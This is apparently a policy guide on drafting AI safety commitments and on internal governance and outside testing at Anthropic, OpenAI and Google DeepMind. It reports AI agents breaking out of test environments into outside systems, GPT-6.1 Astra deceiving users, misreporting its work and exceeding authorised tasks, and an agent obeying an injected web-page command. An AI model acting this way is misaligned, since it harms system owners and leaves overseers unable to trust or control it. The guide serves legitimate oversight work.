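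The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. Apple came last with 13.3%, but it had only about five months to act, while the others had more than 15. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, took the top six places.

Companies did best on marking AI-generated sound and images, with an average of 92.2%. Half of them made no models that generate either and received most of those points automatically, but the other half still averaged 83.9%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the paper gives the average as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results. The two figures differ because Palantir scores zero in the text and 100% in the table of scores, but either would be the lowest average. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through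 their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

The scores in this study are best read as a measure of what companies documented. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to report publicly, and a company has good reason not to describe how it guards its model weights. A point can also overstate what a company achieved. Meta earned one on protecting children for working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse.

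The most useful result for a drafter is how often the scorers disagreed. Their first scores matched in 363 of 480 cases (75.6%), and Wang and colleagues identified ambiguous wording as a core cause of the mismatches. The scorers had no stake in the answer. Companies and officials do, and would probably disagree more often. Meta, for instance, counted documents it had released to everyone as "information sharing", while the researchers gave credit only for information beyond what was public.

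### Listing the actions

This procedure is the author's recommendation and does not describe any company's practice. The drafters first list the promised actions, name the models and stages covered, and define success. They then check cost and feasibility with the technical owner, the person whose team will do the work. Finally, they set a date, record any dissent, and sign.

The policy lead lists the actions by going through the draft, marking each thing that somebody will have to do, and writing a name beside it. The first layer of the Accord contains twelve monitoring tasks, though it looks like one, because it covers two things to monitor (capabilities and alignment) at two stages (training and deployment) in three named areas. That is not counting the clause about access to other systems. If three teams do the monitoring, someone from each needs to read the draft.

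If nobody is named as responsible for an action, it is either a statement of values, which belongs in the preamble, or a job that nobody has agreed to do. Some actions will not apply to the company. In 2023, firms that largely did not develop models promised to protect model weights. Wang and colleagues attributed this to giving every signatory the same text. Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, and OpenAI, which mainly sells access to models, signed the same Accord. Each would do well to tell officials in writing which parts apply to it.

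### Naming the company, the models and the stages

A commitment should name the legal entity that will keep it and should bind any new owner of the business. Musk signed the Accord for xAI, for example, but the White House listed SpaceX among the companies at the December meeting.

The 2023 commitments show why a promise needs to define precisely which models it covers. Wang and colleagues point out that the White House's July definition covered models beyond the "current industry frontier", while its September replacement covered models more powerful than the most advanced one the same company had produced. If a smaller developer builds a model that beats its own previous best but trails the industry leader, only the September wording covers it. The July wording is also ambiguous. If "current" means July 2023, it covers almost every large model released since, but if "current" means the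 time of each release, it covers only a model that overtakes the industry leader. It is safer to name the models in an annex and state which later ones the company will add, for example any that its safety framework requires it to evaluate.

A promise also needs to state which stages of a model's development and use it covers. A promise to test "before release" leaves out everything a company does with a model before the public can use it. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (2026), Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, argued that safeguards should cover risky internal uses as well as public releases. Recent incidents support his argument. According to Mascellino, Anthropic reported four cases in which its models reached outside systems from test environments without permission, and OpenAI and Meta also disclosed testing incidents. A promise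 limited to released products would not have covered these tests.

A dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro concerned the meaning of "release". In Seoul in 2024, Google and the other signatories agreed to assess risks before deploying a model and to report publicly on models' capabilities and limitations, according to AGORA's copy of the commitments. On 25 March 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public, labelled "experimental". It published a model card, a document describing a model and its tests, 22 days later, on 16 April.

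Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google considered the release experimental and intended to publish the model card when the model became generally available. She said the model had already been through safety testing. In an August 2025 open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments and asked it to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it. Google replied in a statement to TIME that it was keeping its commitments, including those made at Seoul, and that its models underwent rigorous checks by the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers.

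Google had the better of the argument on the wording, because the Seoul text sets no deadline for public reports and does not settle whether an experimental version counts as deployed. Its critics had the better of it on the purpose. The risks of a model do not depend on its label, and for three weeks people used this one without the document that was meant to inform them. Two definitions would have prevented most of the dispute:

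- Release is the first day on which anyone other than the company's staff and contracted testers can use the model, whatever the company calls that version.
- To publish is to place the named document, with its test results, on a public web page that needs no login.

A company that wants a trial period for experimental versions can ask for one openly, so that officials who agree to, for example, 20 days know what they have conceded.

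### Defining success: the word "ensure"

The drafters define success by asking what evidence would show that the company had failed. For the Accord's clause about access to technical systems, failure looks easy to show because a single bad event would be enough, but it is much harder to show that the company has succeeded.

Suppose a company tests a new model in 10,000 independent runs that represent the work customers will give it, and the model never enters a system outside its task. This does not show that the rate is zero. If the true rate were 3 in 10,000, a test of this size would still find nothing about 5% of the time, because 0.9997 to the power of 10,000 is roughly 0.05. Statisticians therefore put the 95% upper bound at about 3 in 10,000. In general, the bound after a test with no such events is roughly three divided by the number of runs. At a rate of 3 in 10,000, a million runs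 would produce about 300 events on average.

The calculation also holds only if the company notices every event. If its monitoring catches only 80% of them, a clean log puts a bound of 300 in a million on the events that the monitoring would catch. Dividing by 0.8 gives a bound of about 375 in a million on all events. Engineers can estimate the catch rate by staging 100 break-ins and counting how many trigger an alarm, but if 80 do, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 72%, which would raise the bound to about 417 in a million.

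Independence can be hard to achieve. Suppose the 10,000 runs are 100 tasks repeated 100 times each, and the model's behaviour depends entirely on the task. The company then has only 100 independent observations, and the bound rises to about 3 in 100, or 30,000 in a million.

No amount of testing can bring the bound to zero, so nobody can show in advance that the company has "ensured" the result. The word might still make sense in a commercial contract, where a seller who guarantees a result agrees to pay if it isn't achieved, even if the seller was not at fault. The Accord provides for no payment, so the word transfers no risk and only gives critics something to quote after the next incident.

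It is also unclear which events count. The Accord covers access in "unintended" ways, while the December statement covers access in "unexpected" ways. On 16 October three US agencies (NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA) published voluntary practices for training and testing AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies used a third word, defining a control incident as significant "uninstructed" actions by an agent that get round the limits its operator has set.

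An agent might read a web page containing an attacker's hidden command and obey it by entering a stranger's server. The company would not have intended this, but its engineers may well have expected it, because they know such attacks work. Under the agencies' definition, the agent would be following instructions, since an attacker's command counts as one. The event would therefore break the Accord's clause, arguably fall outside the December wording, and not be primarily a control incident.

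The agencies also advised companies to design controls assuming that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". They published that advice 17 days after the companies signed the commitment containing the word "ensure".

### The clause rewritten

A company can promise what it will do to prevent, detect and respond to such events, because it controls those actions. A first draft, with illustrative numbers, might read as follows:

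**Author's proposal: first draft of the access clause**

From 1 March 2027, whenever the company trains, tests, uses or sells an agent built on a model listed in the annex, it will:

1. let the agent connect only to systems on a written list, through a gateway that records every attempt;
2. stage 100 unauthorised access attempts each month, and repair its monitoring within ten working days if it detects fewer than 90;
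3. stop the agent within 15 minutes of confirming unauthorised access, keep the records, and restart it only when the head of security agrees in writing;
4. send the government the results of each monthly test, including the attempts that it failed to detect.

Access is unauthorised if the system's owner has not permitted it, whether the idea came from the model, a user or an attacker.

A company could obey all four points and still have its agent break into a hospital. A promise about controls can also become a formality if the company buys the gateway but nobody reads its records. The second point guards against this by measuring whether the monitoring works. Officials can also ask for a consequence tied to the outcome, such as a pause and an outside review after any confirmed break-in. The company can keep that promise even though it cannot promise to prevent every break-in.

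Before going further, the policy lead should give the draft and five hypothetical events to two colleagues who took no part in the negotiation, and ask them separately which of the events would break the promise. If they disagree, the wording needs more work. The exercise takes an hour and would probably have revealed the difference between "unintended" and "unexpected".

### Checking the draft with its technical owner

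The technical owner in this example, the head of security, finds two mistakes. A written list of permitted systems works during training and testing, when engineers know what the agent needs. But customers buy agents to browse the open web, and nobody can list every page in advance. She suggests keeping the list for training and testing. After release, the agent could read any public page but log in only with credentials its user had supplied.

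The other mistake is to set the pass mark at the system's average. Her monitoring catches about 90% of attempts, but the count varies by chance from month to month, so with a pass mark of 90 out of 100 it would fail in about 42% of months. She can improve the system until it catches about 94%, which would let it pass in roughly 19 months out of 20, or the policy lead can negotiate a pass mark of 85, which the present system would miss in only about 4% of months.

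She also works out how much staff and machine time the promise will take. The staged attempts take two engineers four days a month, which she can spare. Officials had first asked for evidence that the model breaks into outside systems less than once in a million runs. That would take about three million runs without a break-in. At ten minutes each, they would need 500,000 hours of machine time, or about three weeks on 1,000 machines running continuously. The policy lead can now tell officials how much machine time that evidence would take, and they can decide whether they want it.

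### Dates, dissent and signature

A date should depend on something the company controls. If the deadline is fixed, as in the invented example of 1 June, any delay to the model shortens the testing time. If the company instead promises results 25 working days after the final version is ready, the testers keep their time, but the results can be postponed indefinitely. A good draft therefore counts from the final version and adds a last calendar date, by which the company must either deliver the results or explain in writing why it has not.

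The drafters should also agree what has to exist by the deadline. "Hire an external auditor by 31 December" could mean a signed contract, a team at work or a first report. A company starting from nothing, with four weeks that include Christmas, can realistically only get a contract signed. It should tell officials in early December that this is what it means, while they can still object.

If someone who knows the work thinks the company cannot keep the promise, the policy lead writes that down before anyone signs. For instance, the head of security might doubt that her staff can stop an agent within 15 minutes on a Sunday night. The note needs only a few lines to record who objected, to which words, what would change that person's mind, and who decided to go ahead. Lawyers may dislike the note because an opponent could obtain it in a lawsuit, but the person who objected can testify even if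 nothing was written down. The note also gives the company a reason to add weekend staff before the first failure.

After any required internal approval, the person who signs should see the final text, its cost and any dissent on a single page. Negotiations often produce late changes, and changing one word can undo the earlier work. If an official replaces "monitor" with "ensure" on the last evening, the draft should go back to its technical owner, even if that delays the ceremony.

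### The case for general wording

Some negotiators keep their wording general on purpose, for good reasons. AI changes fast, so a rule that specifies every safeguard "could quickly become obsolete", as National Law Review warned in its account of the Accord. Companies build the same flexibility into their own policies. In an early comparison of three such policies, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that developers expected to revise them as they learned more about the risks. General wording can also bring in signatories who would refuse a detailed text. It gives attackers less information and companies less reason to train their models for a particular test.

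The argument about change applies much more to methods than to duties. A list of today's hacking tests will be out of date within months, but a duty to run hacking tests on a named class of models and report the results will last. Wang and colleagues suggest moving the detail into appendices or supporting documents to keep the main text readable. If the detail is in an annex, the company and the government can review it every six months without renegotiating the promise. In the access clause, the list of models and the pass mark would go into the annex, while the duty to measure the monitoring would stay in the main text.

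Security concerns justify less vagueness than companies might claim. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft each published enough about protecting model weights to earn two of the three points in the study, and Wang and colleagues concluded that other companies could probably disclose more without harming their security. If some details are too sensitive to publish, the company can put them in a confidential annex and release a summary.

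Vague wording is harder to argue against when it attracts more signatures, because a vague text with six names may do more good than a precise one with two, depending on what follows. The Accord's first text relied on words like "believe" and "should", but it led to more specific ones, and its signatories had accepted dates within ten weeks. The 2023 commitments had no comparable follow-up, and 17 months later outside researchers still could not tell whether many of the companies had kept them. If a policy lead accepts general wording to secure an agreement, she should ask for the same document to set a date for the next meeting.

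General wording is also the only kind that can cover a danger nobody has thought of. If a company must tell the government about any serious new risk, the drafters cannot list those risks in advance, but they can specify who in the company decides what counts as serious and how many days that person has to decide.

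## Deciding inside the company whether a commitment has been met

A company can check some commitments against its records, such as a commitment to have a signed contract with an auditor by 1 January. Others require a judgement about risk. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy models with high-risk capabilities until the risks are "sufficiently minimized", and two competent people can read the same test results and disagree about whether the company has done that.

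The judgement can have legal consequences. OpenAI makes a similar promise in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with SB 53 and the EU Code. Whoever settles the disagreement inside OpenAI is therefore also deciding whether the company is obeying Californian law, though a court could later rule otherwise. Anthropic covers SB 53 in a separate document, so a lapse under its safety framework, the RSP, does not automatically break the law.

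### From a test result to a release

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's RSP, effective from 8 July 2026, the company writes a Risk Report every three to six months on its public models and its riskiest internal ones. Experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and release. The case below is invented but follows the same steps.

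A company has promised a government that it will put extra safeguards on any model that significantly helps people with basic scientific training to make a biological weapon. Its evaluators ask 40 science graduates to plan a harmless procedure that resembles one stage of the work. Of the 20 who use the new model, 11 succeed, compared with 5 of the 20 who use only a search engine. The model seems to raise the success rate by 30 percentage points, but with so few people the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 point to 59, so the true effect could be almost zero or very large.

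At this stage the head of evaluations can delay the process by asking for a larger trial. With 160 people and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to between 16 and 44 points, but the trial would take several more weeks. Policy staff have no say in what the result means, but they need it early so that they don't promise officials a release date that the trial has made doubtful.

The experts who write the risk judgement can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, that it hasn't, or that they can't rule out that it has. OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, and it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out. In August 2026 the company thought GPT-6 Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It paused much of its work on the model until that work could meet a tougher security standard,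 according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. After more evaluations, the company concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model did meet the threshold. If OpenAI had waited for that conclusion, it would have worked on Astra for several weeks with weaker security.

The drafters can't block a release themselves, but a chief executive will find it awkward to ignore a written statement that "we can't rule it out." Policy staff may advise on the draft, and they know better than anyone what the company has done to warn the public and press for regulation. Anthropic sometimes has to consider marginal risk, the argument that its own models add little to a danger that rivals' models already pose. If it relies partly on that argument when the overall danger is high, its Risk Report must describe those efforts.

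Anthropic next asks staff to look for weak methods and missing evidence in the draft, and usually consults trusted outsiders as well. In the invented case, a biologist objects that the volunteers had one afternoon to learn to use the model, whereas a real attacker would have months. Neither she nor a policy officer who comments on the same draft can stop the process. But under Anthropic's procedure, the internal feedback goes to the executives with the draft, and later to the board, so the directors can read her objection even if the drafters reject it.

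The chief executive and the RSO then make "the ultimate determination" under the RSP. Either could presumably stop a release by refusing to approve it, since the RSP also makes the RSO responsible for approving relevant deployment decisions. The RSP has no rule for resolving a disagreement between them. Policy staff have no vote. In the invented case, the executives treat the threshold as crossed, order the extra safeguards and delay the release by two weeks.

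Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect some of the directors, usually learn of the decision after the executives have made it. But if marginal risk "plays a major role" in the decision, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report, and either can stop the process by refusing.

Anthropic does not tie Risk Reports to individual models, so it can release a model between two reports. It must publish a separate analysis if that model is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. Anthropic also puts some internal models into use between reports, and in the next report it must consider whether those decisions still look reasonable.

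OpenAI makes more of its decisions before release. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needs one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees and another before it is released to the public. OpenAI would like to start even earlier, and argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. This is a proposal for the industry, and OpenAI was still working on its own framework for it in late September.

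A decision to release also needs to specify what would cause the company to reconsider it. OpenAI records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable changes could undermine that reasoning. In the invented case, the company might record that its decision assumes a filter that blocks 99% of dangerous requests. If the rate falls to 90%, ten times as many dangerous requests get through, and the head of evaluations should be able to reopen the decision without waiting for the next report. The policy lead receives the decision and its conditions together, because an official who hears only that the model passed will not know what could change that decision.

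### Who holds the powers

| Body | Power over a release | Who appoints it | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's RSO | Decides with the chief executive | The RSP does not specify | The RSP does not specify |
| Anthropic's board | Must approve if marginal risk plays a major role | Shareholders and the Trust | Shareholders and the Trust, by changing directors |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Same approval, and can request an outside review | Existing trustees | A large supermajority of shareholders can change its powers |
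| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Recommends | OpenAI's leadership | OpenAI's leadership |
| OpenAI's leadership | Approves or rejects recommendations | The company's board | The board and its safety committee |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Oversees, and can halt a release | The OpenAI Foundation's board | The OpenAI Foundation's board |
| Google DeepMind's councils | Review and approve plans for dangerous capabilities | Not clear from outside | Not clear from outside |

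At Anthropic, most of the authority rests with two executives. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, became Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) in 2024, according to the news site AI Productivity. The current policy does not name who holds the post. As a co-founder, Kaplan is harder to dismiss than an ordinary manager, which helps if he has to refuse the chief executive. But he also holds shares whose value may depend on the model's release.

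According to Anthropic's version log (2026), a revision in April this year gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve or reject the choice of reviewers, and entitled it to regular briefings. The right to request a review is probably the most useful, because the trustees can use it without first persuading the executives that something is wrong.

The board and the Trust's right to approve a report is weaker than it looks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* described it as applying when a decision rests partly on marginal risk, but in the current text marginal risk has to play "a major role". The RSO makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation", so the RSO probably decides which decisions meet that test, despite being one of the two executives who would lose their final say when it is met. The board or the Trust could avoid this conflict of interest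 by making that decision itself.

OpenAI created its Safety Advisory Group in 2023 as an advisory body, and the Preparedness Framework of April 2025 kept it in that role. The group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees those decisions. The chief executive can therefore release a model against the group's advice unless the directors step in.

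Outsiders cannot easily tell whether policy staff have a voice in the group. In 2023 OpenAI listed its Policy Research team among those that would suggest safeguards, although policy research is different from government relations. The 2025 framework does not name the group's members, as *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* pointed out. The list of people who may propose changes to the *Frontier Governance Framework* includes the general counsel, the chief compliance officer and several safety leaders, but does not mention public policy. A head of global affairs could propose a change only as a member of the executive leadership.

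OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. That month it also dissolved its Preparedness team, which had tested whether models could aid biological or cyber attacks, and moved the work to other groups, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *OpenAI's IPO Push Dissolved Its Catastrophic-Risk Safety Team* (Goryachev, 2026). In November OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. If "may" is deliberate, some decisions no longer need the group's advice, and a government that relies on the 2025 framework should ask OpenAI which decisions still need it.

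OpenAI's board committee on safety and security has firmer powers. The company made it independent in September 2024, with the authority to delay launches, as Peters reported in The Verge. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor, chairs it, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, is no longer a member. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general recorded that the committee could require safeguards and halt a release. The committee belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation but covers the whole company. Paul Christiano, who had worked at CAISI, joined it in September 2026. He also attends the company's own board as a non-voting observer.

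OpenAI makes the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides its models in the EU, responsible for overseeing risks under the EU Code. The framework has no procedure for cases where these directors object to a model that the American committee has accepted. They could presumably keep the model off the European market, but a subsidiary's directors rarely defy the parent company.

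Google DeepMind divides the work among several councils. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reached a warning level for a dangerous capability needed a response plan, which went for approval to bodies "such as" the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. Because of the words "such as", an outsider could not tell which council had to approve a given plan, or whether one could overrule another. In April 2025, Shane Legg, a co-founder, led the AGI Safety Council, and Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council. Their seniority suggests that the councils had real influence but were not independent of management. Google has since revised the framework and may have changed the councils too.

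### Operators, overseers and auditors

Banks and other regulated firms often divide responsibility for risk among three groups, in what risk managers call the three lines model. Operators run the business and its controls, overseers set rules for the operators and check their work, and internal auditors examine both groups and report to the board. In an AI company, the engineers who train models and maintain safeguards are operators, and the executive responsible for the safety framework is an overseer.

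The auditors are the group most likely to be missing. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the RSP and reported four lapses. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late. It had changed a test of autonomy without updating the policy, although the policy arguably required an update. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability, such as taking the best of several attempts. Tests in one area had not been designed to show the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk, and it deserves credit for publishing them.

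The late evaluation probably mattered little, but the missing techniques could matter a great deal, because a model given too few attempts at a task can seem less able than it is. An auditor could have found that gap within days by comparing the test logs with the written policy. Instead, the company learned of the lapses, or at least reported them, when it was ready to replace the policy, and it alone judged how serious they were.

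An outside review that Anthropic commissions about once a year partly addresses this concern. The reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. If the company skips a step in January, it may have released several models by the time the reviewer discovers this in December. Internal auditors work all year, know where the company keeps its records and can read material that it would not show to outsiders.

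Internal auditors are still employees, so they need a manager who doesn't run the work they examine. The board should appoint the head of audit, set her budget and decide whether to dismiss her. Good auditors will also be hard to find, because few people can both audit a company and recognise a badly run model test. If the head of audit has to choose, she should hire people who can read the test logs and teach them auditing, because a team that can't read the logs may end up checking only that forms are signed.

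The EU Code closely resembles the three lines model. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories should assign four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The table matches these to the published arrangements at two companies.

**Author's mapping of responsibilities**

| Function | EU Code | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | Ownership, by executives who also run research or product | Research, product and safeguards teams | Research and product teams |
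| Overseers | Support and monitoring, by an executive who runs neither | RSO | Safety Advisory Group, legal and compliance staff |
| Auditors | Assurance, by internal audit or an equivalent, with outside help where appropriate | Internal reviews and a yearly outside review of procedure | Yearly assessment of the framework |
| Board level | Oversight, by a board committee or another independent body | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Safety and Security Committee, OpenAI Ireland's board |

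Under the Code, companies can assign the responsibilities to suit their size and structure, and they involve internal auditors "if available". Companies have good reason to adopt the more detailed version, because those that follow it can presume they have complied. That version bars the executive who monitors risk from also running research or product development. If Kaplan is still both RSO and chief science officer, Anthropic may have to name someone else for that role in Europe or explain why its own arrangement is adequate.

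OpenAI has a similar difficulty with its auditors. Its legal staff run the process for updating the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and the factors they consider help determine when the company assesses the framework. An internal auditor should be separate from both jobs. However, the public document only summarizes what OpenAI has prepared for the EU, and the full version may assign the work differently.

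SB 53 requires much less. A large developer must describe its internal governance and explain how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. The law does not require a risk officer, a board vote or an internal auditor. A company could comply by writing that its chief executive decides alone after reading a two-page memo, provided it follows that procedure.

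The law sets stricter rules for how companies handle employees' concerns. Large developers must let employees report dangers anonymously, and officers and directors must receive those reports at least every quarter. This gives the board information that hasn't passed through the chief executive. An engineer who thinks the company has misrepresented a test can reach the directors even if the framework gives her no part in the decision.

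### GPT-4o and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. Two months later, the Washington Post reported that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush a new testing process to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. Anonymous sources told the Post that the company had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. The tests took about a week. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had not cut corners on safety but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the preparedness team told the Post that there had been enough time to finish the tests but that the company was rethinking its approach.

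Both sides therefore agreed that the schedule had been tight, but they disagreed about whether that had harmed the work. The reporting gives good reason to think that the launch date came first and that the evaluators had to fit around it. It does not establish that a test gave the wrong answer, or that safety staff recommended a delay and were overruled. OpenAI could say that it had kept to the wording of its 2023 White House commitment, because it had tested the model before release and the text set no minimum testing time.

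OpenAI had planned to add GPT-6.1 Astra to ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, in October 2026, but changed its plans in September because of internal test results. In those tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes failed to report accurately what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model.

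Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and telling users what it had done. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Jain told the Journal that Astra had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which the report did not identify. The model had improved in other ways, such as being less likely to give up on difficult tasks, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised action.

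This is better evidence of technical influence than anything in a framework, because the company gave up a planned product and its head of safety systems explained why. It did this a day before its annual developer conference, when a new model would have been welcome. But Jain's statements don't show who made the decision. The safety team may have refused to approve the release, or it may have made a recommendation that the chief executive was glad to accept.

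Holding the model back may also have done OpenAI little harm. The company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and added two more GPT-6 models the week before, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. It was also under scrutiny after its agents broke into outside systems over the summer, and another incident would have been damaging. In November OpenAI said it was "holding back" GPT-6.1 Astra while it needed more time, so it may still release a version. A harder test would come if the safety team objected to a model that OpenAI badly needed, at a time of little outside scrutiny.

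It is hard to find the reasons for the decision in the published thresholds. METR's December 2025 comparison lists three subjects covered by the Preparedness Framework: biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Astra's reported faults concerned obedience and honesty. The *Frontier Governance Framework* does cover loss of control, but OpenAI describes most of its tiers for that risk as exploratory. The company seems to have applied a stricter standard than its published rules required. That was probably good for users, but a government could not have predicted the decision from those rules, and it would have struggled to object if OpenAI had released the model.

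### Can appointees check the chief executive?

The main objection to these arrangements is that a body appointed by the chief executive cannot check the chief executive, who can reject its advice, replace its members or set its budget. The members know this when they write their recommendations. The objection applies most clearly to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, since the leadership appoints the group and decides whether to follow its advice. It also applies to any RSO whose job depends on the chief executive.

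Defenders can reply that an adviser can influence decisions without a veto, because executives take a risk when they overrule a written warning that directors, courts or journalists may read after an accident. This argument depends on the warning reaching people outside the executive team. Anthropic's procedure sends internal criticism to the board and the Trust with every Risk Report. A company whose executives choose what the board sees can't make the same argument.

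Both companies also have bodies that the chief executive doesn't appoint, and OpenAI's directors have an unusual duty. When directors of the restructured company decide on safety and security, they must consider only its mission, so they can't defend a dangerous release by pointing to profits. This is one of 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured before they allowed the restructuring, and the coalition Not For Private Gain (2026) considers it the most important. But directors who want to release a model can usually find a reason connected with the mission, such as the benefits of wider access, and nobody can easily prove that they were thinking of revenue.

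OpenAI's history suggests that formal independence is not enough. In November 2023 its board dismissed Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats. Helen Toner, one of the three, said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Bret Taylor, who became chair after Altman's return, replied that a law firm's review had found the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or security.

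Whichever account is right, the board had the legal power to remove the chief executive but could not make its decision last. A board is more likely to succeed in halting a single release, because staff are unlikely to resign in large numbers over a two-week delay and investors can tolerate one. To use that power well, the directors need to know about the problem before the launch, so Toner's complaint about information matters even if the dismissal had other causes.

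Outside pressure may help. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleged that the company's culture put growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has yet ruled on that claim. The same week, OpenAI announced that four outside organisations would examine its models and safeguards from within the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes terms that allow one of them, Apollo Research, to publish unfavourable findings but let OpenAI ask it to remove confidential evidence. The assessors can give directors a second account of the risks, but the terms Apollo has described do not allow it to stop a launch.

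The objection is therefore right about advisory groups and only partly right about boards. The author proposes giving technical staff a limited power that the chief executive can't remove. The safety framework lead could hold any release for ten working days by giving written reasons, and only the board's safety committee could end the hold early. The chief executive would also need the committee's agreement before dismissing the lead. If the leadership rejected a safety recommendation when no hold was in place, the committee would receive the recommendation and the leadership's reasons the same day.

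Policy staff could not start or end a hold, but the policy lead would learn of one within hours because a government might be waiting for the model or planning an announcement around it. A ten-day hold would often leave enough time to repeat a doubtful test, and would do little commercial damage if it proved mistaken. The person with the power to start a hold might still be reluctant to delay a launch that colleagues have worked towards for months. If a year passes without a hold, the head of internal audit should ask her whether she had no reason to start one or was afraid to.

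## Agreeing tests with governments and external assessors

A company's own evaluators know its models best, but officials have reason to doubt a company's assessment of itself. They can send government testers or ask the company to hire an external assessor, an organisation outside both the company and the government that examines the company's models or controls. The Frontier Model Forum argues that external assessments complement internal safety work but can't replace it, because insiders know the systems and outsiders bring independent methods. How much outsiders learn depends largely on the terms they agree with the company beforehand.

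### The terms of a testing agreement

A testing agreement should settle nine matters. The table shows which team should set the company's position on each, based on the division of decisions proposed earlier.

**Author's proposal: who sets the company's position**

| Term | Team | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Technical | Engineers know which version will resemble the released one, and which later changes would make the results out of date. |
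| Safeguards on or off | Technical | The choice determines whether the test measures the model's ability or its protection. |
| Depth of access | Both | The policy lead negotiates, evaluators judge whether the access is sufficient, and security staff judge whether it is safe. |
| Time | Both | Policy staff know when officials need an answer, and evaluators know how long a sound one takes. |
| Confidentiality | Policy, with lawyers | The company may owe similar promises to several governments. Security staff list what needs protection. |
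| Choice of tests | Technical | The outside tester should choose. Evaluators can advise on what is feasible. |
| First sight of results | Both | Engineers need to start repairs while policy staff prepare to answer officials. |
| Publication | Both | The policy lead negotiates, and evaluators make sure that the terms can't hide an unwelcome result. |
| Duties after a finding | Both | Engineers choose the repair, and policy staff tell each government that relied on the old result. |

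To test an AI agent, external assessors need access to its software tools and a record of its steps, as well as the model. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots and prompted them as a user would. But an agent uses tools over many steps, and testers who don't examine every step can miss a huge mistake, Sayash Kapoor, a researcher joining the University of California, Berkeley, warned in the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

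When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI supplied the final version, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up its programming tool, according to METR (2026). Technical staff presumably had to prepare most of that, and a policy lead who had promised "access to the model" might not have allowed for their time.

Access is of little use to testers who don't have time to read what they receive. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, outside researchers spent six days in total at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", whose judgement they considered much worse than a human researcher's.

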